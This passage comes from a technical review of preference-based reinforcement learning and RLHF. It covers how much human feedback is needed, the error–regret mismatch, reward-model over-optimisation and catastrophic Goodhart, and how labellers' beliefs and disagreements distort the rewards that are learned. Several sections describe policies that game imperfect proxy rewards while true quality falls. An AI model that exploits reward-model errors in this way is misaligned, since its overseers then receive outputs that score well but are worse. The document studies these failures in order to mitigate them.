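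Wang and colleagues also identify two cases in which no number of comparisons is enough. In the first, people always pick the better run, so the agent learns only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the second, the agent doesn't know how the difference in reward between two outcomes affects how often people pick the better one. It may learn that people pick one outcome over another 80 per cent of the time, but it can't work out the difference in reward from this.

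In theory, asking people to rank K runs at once reduces the number of queries by up to a factor of K. Wang and colleagues caution that this reduction may be an artefact of the model. In their proof, a person ranks several copies of the same two runs and judges each pair independently, which a real person is unlikely to do.

If people's preferences are circular, no reward function fits them. The agent can instead look for a policy whose runs people prefer at least half the time when compared with any other policy's runs. When preferences depend only on how a run ends, Wang and colleagues' method finds such a policy with about S²AH³/ε² comparisons, making one comparison per pair of runs.

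### Asking only when unsure

A deployed agent has to earn reward while it learns, so its total regret across all its runs matters as well as its final policy. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) study how much regret an agent can avoid by asking for more preference feedback.

In each round, their agent makes one run with its newest policy and one with the policy from the round before. It samples pairs of plausible reward functions and measures how much they disagree about the difference in reward between the two runs. It asks the person only if the average disagreement is above a threshold. Using an older policy for the second run avoids comparing two runs of the same policy, which become more alike as the agent settles on one way of acting.

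Over T rounds, the designer can choose any β between 0 and ½ and get regret that grows as T^(1−β) from a number of queries that grows as T^(2β). For a million rounds, leaving out all other factors, the options include:

| β | Regret | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many queries, the same 1/ε² relationship as in Zhan's bound. No algorithm can do better in general. Wu and Sun cite a 2023 lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, which shows that any algorithm with regret of T^(1−β) must make about T^(2β) queries on some problem, even if problems are limited to a single step. Wu and Sun's query count matches this bound only in its dependence on T. It also grows with the fourth power of the number of features, which they say may be improvable.

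Ji, He and Gu (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* that the number of queries need not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. They study a one-step problem in which the agent chooses an answer to each prompt, and they assume that the best answer beats every worse one by at least a fixed gap in reward. About d²/gap² comparisons are then enough, however many prompts follow. This is consistent with the lower bound, which covers problems with arbitrarily small gaps. The gap plays a similar role to Kong and Yang's margin, because the agent can identify the best answer once its errors are smaller than the gap.

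Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version on a language model, using a dataset of 62,000 comparisons. This version used the dataset's labels only where the model's predictions were uncertain, and used the predictions themselves elsewhere. It matched ordinary direct preference optimisation with about half the labels.

### Making the search practical

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that finding the two policies Zhan's method needs is computationally intractable, even in environments with few states. They replace the search with random sampling. Each round, the agent draws a reward function at random, with a wider spread where it knows less, and trains a policy on it with any standard algorithm. A person then compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous round's policy.

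This takes about κd³/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. That is lower than Zhan's κ²d²/ε² when κ is larger than d. With ten features, Zhan's count is about half as large as the newer one if returns differ by at most 1. If they can differ by 5, the newer count is about one-fifteenth of Zhan's.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also apply optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the most informative measurements. The agent collects a large batch of paired runs before asking people any questions. It then picks pairs one at a time, always choosing the one that adds most to a standard measure of information about the weights. It stops when questions about the chosen pairs are as informative as asking once about every pair in the batch. People can answer a whole batch of questions in parallel, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the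 number of rounds.

The researchers prove that this version's regret is higher by at most a constant factor. They do not prove that it needs fewer labels, and Sekhari's lower bound rules out a large saving in the worst case. In the researchers' experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a cart and a program answered the comparisons. The version with experimental design reached the best performance with significantly fewer queries.

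### Demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's method of matching a demonstrator's feature totals comes with a bound of its own. The agent doesn't know the demonstrator's true averages, so it estimates them from m recorded runs. If every feature is between 0 and 1 at each step, its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the error in its average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For all k averages to be accurate enough at once, except with probability δ, it is sufficient that

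m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2k/δ)

The agent can then find a policy whose return is within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are, provided their absolute values add up to at most 1.

With ten features and a discount factor of 0.98, the highest possible return is 50. By the formula, about 12,000 complete demonstrations are enough to come within 5 points of the demonstrator with 95 per cent confidence. Abbeel and Ng's own driving experiment used two minutes of driving per style. The formula's number is so high partly because it allows for the demonstrator's runs varying as much as possible, whereas one run would be enough if every run had the same totals.

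This bound doesn't contain κ, because the agent never has to infer how strong a person's preferences are from their choices. But it compares the agent only with the demonstrator, while the bounds for comparisons and labels guarantee a policy close to the best one possible.

The table sets the results side by side, without constants or logarithms.

| Result | Signal | Main assumptions | Amount of feedback |
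| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and Yang | "Good" or "bad" for single actions | Rewards of 0 or 1; a margin of Δ | H · dim² / Δ² |
| Zhan and colleagues | Comparisons of runs | Reward is a weighted sum of d features; Bradley–Terry choices | κ²d² / ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues | Comparisons of actions | As above, but for advantages | κ²d² / ε², with a smaller κ |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons with a reference run | Known link between reward and choices; a learner that tolerates errors of g | κ² · dim² / g² |
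| Wu and Sun | Comparisons of runs | Reward and dynamics both linear in known features | T^(2β), for regret of T^(1−β) |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Comparisons of runs | Weighted sum; Bradley–Terry choices; a reliable learning algorithm | κd³ / ε² |
| Ji and colleagues | Comparisons of answers | One step; weighted sum; a minimum gap in reward | d² / gap² |
| Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations | Weighted sum of k features | k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) |

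Only the bounds with a margin or a gap avoid the factor of 1/ε². In those settings the agent only has to identify the better option, while in the others it also has to estimate how much better that option is.

### How close are the bounds to the minimum?

For fixed sets of comparisons, recent work comes close to the minimum feedback needed. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a pool of paired answers to prompts, like those used to train reward models for language models. The agent must predict the better answer in every pair and may choose which pairs to ask about.

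Standard experimental design collects labels for the pairs whose difference in reward is least certain. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes labels. If the possible values of a difference run from 2 to 6, the better answer is already clear, but if they run from −0.1 to 0.2, either answer could be better. Their algorithms concentrate on pairs whose range of possible differences still includes zero. In one example with ten unrelated pairs, nine have a clear winner and one is nearly tied, with a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the standard approach needs 10/0.1² = 1,000 labels, and a simple version of theirs needs 10 + 1/0.1² = 110.

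They also prove a lower bound specific to the given pool. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a fixed constant, the main term of their upper bound is at most 1.4 times this lower bound if people agree 90 per cent of the time on the clearest pair, and about 13 times if they agree 99 per cent.

The main term leaves out a warm-up phase, for which Zhao and Jun give explicit constants. For ten features, a pool of 1,000 pairs, a 5 per cent chance of failure and 90 per cent agreement on the clearest pair, the warm-up formula gives roughly ten million labels. If people are right at least 80 per cent of the time on every pair, an agent could get the same guarantee with 56,000 labels by ignoring the features, asking about each pair 56 times and taking the majority answer. The formula shows how the label count grows as problems get harder, but it is useless for deciding how many labels to collect.

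A 2026 lower bound covers labellers whose answers are systematically wrong as well as noisy. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers K episodes with M labels for each. It proves that on some problems, any algorithm's regret is at least about the larger of

√(dHK/M) and ω

where ω limits how far the labellers' answers depart from the true preferences, added up over all episodes. For 10,000 episodes of 50 steps with ten features, the first term is about 2,200 with one label per episode and 220 with a hundred. If ω is 1,000, the regret can't be guaranteed to fall below about 1,000, however many labellers the designer hires.

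## Why do the guarantees fall short of practice?

That last bound allows for people who are systematically wrong, but few other results do. Most guarantees assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of candidates, that the class is simple, that errors are independent, and that people choose according to a known formula. There is evidence against all four assumptions, yet working systems often succeed with far fewer labels than the bounds require.

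### Is the true reward among the candidates?

More labels bring a fitted reward closer to the true one only if the true one is among the candidates. Suppose the coffee robot's candidate rewards depend only on speed and spills, but people in the office also dislike the rattle its wheels make when it goes fast. They will prefer slow deliveries, and the robot will learn a reward that favors slowness itself. More comparisons made with the same wheels would only strengthen that preference. If someone then fits quieter wheels, the robot will still drive slowly.

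Nobody can test this assumption directly on people, because nobody has their true reward to compare with the candidates. Many experiments on language models therefore use a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labels the data for "proxy" models, and researchers can check the results against it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture.

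In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. When they trained every proxy on the same 90,000 comparisons, the larger ones led to higher gold reward. The smaller proxies may have been unable to represent the gold reward, but larger proxies may also just learn more from the same data.

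### Is the class simple?

If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, exact answers to ten well-chosen questions determine the answers to all the others. Reward models for language don't learn that quickly. In Gao's experiments, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. They improved with four times as much data, but not with four passes over the same data.

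Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse the opposite extreme, a reward with no structure at all. Each possible response has its own reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a comparison reveals nothing about any response outside it. They prove that the average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

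Here M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new policy than under the reference.

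The formula resembles the one for picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If K is large enough not to matter, increasing 2pM from a thousand to a million raises the limit only from 3.7σ to 5.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between M = 600 and M = 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach closely followed a curve of the form a + b√(ln M). On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came by about 10,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The labels came from a model, so the curve for human labels could differ.

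### Are the errors independent?

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, the gold reward still followed the same kind of curve, though less closely.

People's mistakes are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and estimates that noise affects a small share of labels in some public datasets and nearly half in others. Some of those labels may reflect honest differences of opinion. But if labellers routinely overrate confident answers to medical questions, for example, collecting more of their labels will reinforce the error.

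Errors in the finished reward model also matter. Suppose its predictions equal the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. If an answer's predicted reward is 2 points above the mean, its true reward is, on average, only 1 point above the mean. The agent gets half the predicted improvement, but a higher prediction still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward eventually fell as predicted reward rose, so independent noise can't be the only cause.

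### Why a small average error can mean a large loss

Suppose a reward model overrates 0.1 per cent of its training data by 10 points and is right about everything else. Its mean error is 0.01, so it would look almost perfect on a test with similar data. But the overrated cases may well have the highest predicted rewards, and training would then steer the agent toward them. If the agent's policy produces only those cases, the model overrates the policy by 10 points, a thousand times the mean error. Low error on the data therefore does not guarantee low regret for a policy trained with the reward model, a problem called the error–regret mismatch.

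Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the damage:

error in the policy's expected reward ≤ C · √(mean squared error on the training data)

The coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from the training data. We divide each case's probability under the policy by its probability in the training data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data. It equals 1 if the policy and the training data have the same distribution.

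In the example, the mean squared error is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. The policy makes each overrated case 1,000 times as common, so C is √(0.001 × 1,000²), or about 32. The limit is √0.1 × √1,000 = 10, which equals the actual error, so these two quantities alone can't give a tighter limit. If the policy does something that never appears in the training data, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

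Optimisation tends to increase C because it is meant to make highly rewarded behaviour more common than it was in the data. Exploring thoroughly before asking for labels limits this growth, and so does asking for new labels throughout training, as Christiano's system did.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes as optimisation against a fixed proxy continues. In one method, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

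best-of-n: d · (α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. A larger policy model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. In Pan's simulations, by contrast, agents often did more harm as their networks grew.

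The same rise and fall still occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. In an experiment on medical questions, the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

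With language models too, a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used their verdicts to train other models to write. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating.

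In one comparison, the judge and writer each had 4 billion parameters. The writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 points, while the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. Some versions of the reasoning judges saved partway through training also trained better writers than later, more accurate versions did.

Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, trained by the same method as the verdict-only judges, so it may have favoured the writers those judges trained. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

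### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising divergence from a reference policy. With a penalty of strength c, as before, the best policy reweights each answer by exp(predicted reward / c). Suppose the reference policy produces the overrated cases from the earlier example 0.1 per cent of the time, and all answers are in fact equally good. The best policy produces the overrated cases

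- 0.7 per cent of the time if c is 5
- 13 per cent of the time if c is 2
- 96 per cent of the time if c is 1.

A strong penalty limits the error, but it also limits real improvements. When c is 5 and one answer really is 2 points better than another, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by only about 1.5.

In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence, though Gao warns that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues derive how much divergence to allow. Their limit stops rising once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), so the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

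The penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether it does depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The table shows the divergence a policy needs to raise its average predicted reward by 10 using a single kind of worthless answer. Under the reference policy, an answer overrated by X has probability 1/X² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−X) in the light-tailed case.

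| Answer overrated by | How often the policy must give it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If errors in the predicted reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous predicted reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, loosening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

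Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would diverge by 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in predicted reward. This makes the catastrophic case look unlikely for these models. But the errors are probably not independent of the true reward, so they conclude that the penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked.

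### Do people compare total reward?

Most of the bounds for comparisons, and most of the systems, assume that a person prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Their model uses a clip's regret, which is how much return its actions lose compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

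regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the return the agent could still earn from a state by acting perfectly.

Suppose every move costs 1 point and the agent is five moves from its goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose at random. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of total reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first.

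In an online study, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10×10 grid, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. A model based on regret predicted these answers better than one based on total reward, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent, and the total reward model about 54 per cent. Both models left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

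The total-reward model has another weakness when runs can vary in length. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model's predicted preference between them stays the same. But the change turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1 per move, and an agent trained on that reward will avoid the goal so it can keep moving. Knox and colleagues found that the standard model performed very badly in grid worlds unless they corrected for this. The problem doesn't show up in many experiments because every run is the same length.

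The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, so this objection applies mainly to short clips of robots and games.

The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise the best action. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two that assumes people know less.

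An agent with the wrong model of how a person chooses can infer the wrong reward. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that the inferred reward was far less accurate when the agent wrongly assumed Boltzmann choices than when it knew the person's biases. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An agent that assumes they saw both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that an agent can even infer the opposite of the true reward if it is wrong about which options were available.

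### What teachers believe

People can also give misleading feedback because they misunderstand the environment. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly university students. Participants helped plan a character's route to a cookie across a grid with cliffs. The researchers told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the character move.

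Each participant compared routes, corrected routes by dragging points, and placed obstacles that stopped a plan and forced a new one. Telling people that the ground was slippery made them think a route along the edge was riskier, which shifted their feedback by about 0.46 standard deviations towards routes suited to slippery ground. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not solve the problem.

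An agent that knows the ground is stable, and assumes its teacher knows this too, would infer that the teacher likes long detours. The trial didn't train such an agent, and it used an unusually stark contrast between safe and dangerous ground. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs didn't explain, so some people may have just followed the hint. Watching the character walk safely along an edge might have corrected a false belief, but a cautious teacher might never let it try.

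Human feedback can also mislead an agent when the teacher overestimates its abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. A perfect driver should take the short road, but an agent that drives imperfectly may go over the edge if its teacher prefers that road. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, labels from a teacher who assumed a perfect agent often led to worse policies than labels from one with more realistic expectations.

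### When people disagree

Most systems fit one reward to everyone's pooled choices. Suppose 60 per cent of people consistently prefer answer A and the other 40 per cent prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices with a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and treats the minority's choices as mistakes. A policy that maximises this reward always gives answer A, so 40 per cent of people always get the answer they like less.

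Disagreement also weakens the guarantees. In this example, the margin in Kong and Yang's bound is only 0.1, although nobody made a mistake. If the split were 52 to 48, the bound would be 25 times as large, and with an even split no number of labels would be enough. More labellers would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't remove it.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or different values as well as from error. It cites a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries that found that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. Conflicting labels can also distort what a reward model learns. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting.

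Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked to choose between two answers will pick one even when they have no stable opinion, and that researchers don't yet have tools to identify the resulting labels.

### Why fewer labels can be enough

One explanation for the gap between the bounds and practice is that a bound has to cover the hardest problem its assumptions allow, and real tasks are usually easier. Kong and Yang's small simulation needed far fewer labels than their formula gives, which fits this explanation. For errors in the choice model, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in a person's behaviour, if chosen to do the most damage, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But they also prove that, under assumptions they consider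 reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model. They checked this second result in control tasks with simulated and human data, but it does not establish how many labels a typical task needs.

Pretraining could also reduce the number of labels, because a network that already represents the relevant differences between behaviours only has to learn which ones people care about. Hejna and Sadigh's experiments with robot arms directly support this, although the pretraining moved much of the labelling to earlier tasks.

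The evidence for language models is weaker. In Raychev's study, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge 60.0 per cent of the time before training on its labels and 83.2 per cent afterwards. General pretraining had therefore not provided most of the information needed to predict these preferences. In Gao's experiments, larger reward models improved faster with more data, but every model had been pretrained. None of these studies trained the same network from scratch for comparison, so we can't tell from them how many labels pretraining saved.

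The third explanation is that a good policy doesn't require an exact reward. In Knox's delivery game, reaching the destination is worth 50 points, but an agent that learned a value of 40 would normally take the same route. The researchers tested this by dividing the human answers into smaller training sets. With about 180 or more comparisons, both choice models always led to nearly optimal policies, even though the total-reward model described people's choices less well. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often.

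This is the most direct test of the third explanation with human labels, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without them, it did worse than random behaviour. The grid also has only 100 cells, so a few hundred clips can cover much of it, leaving the agent little chance to find an overrated situation that nobody has judged.
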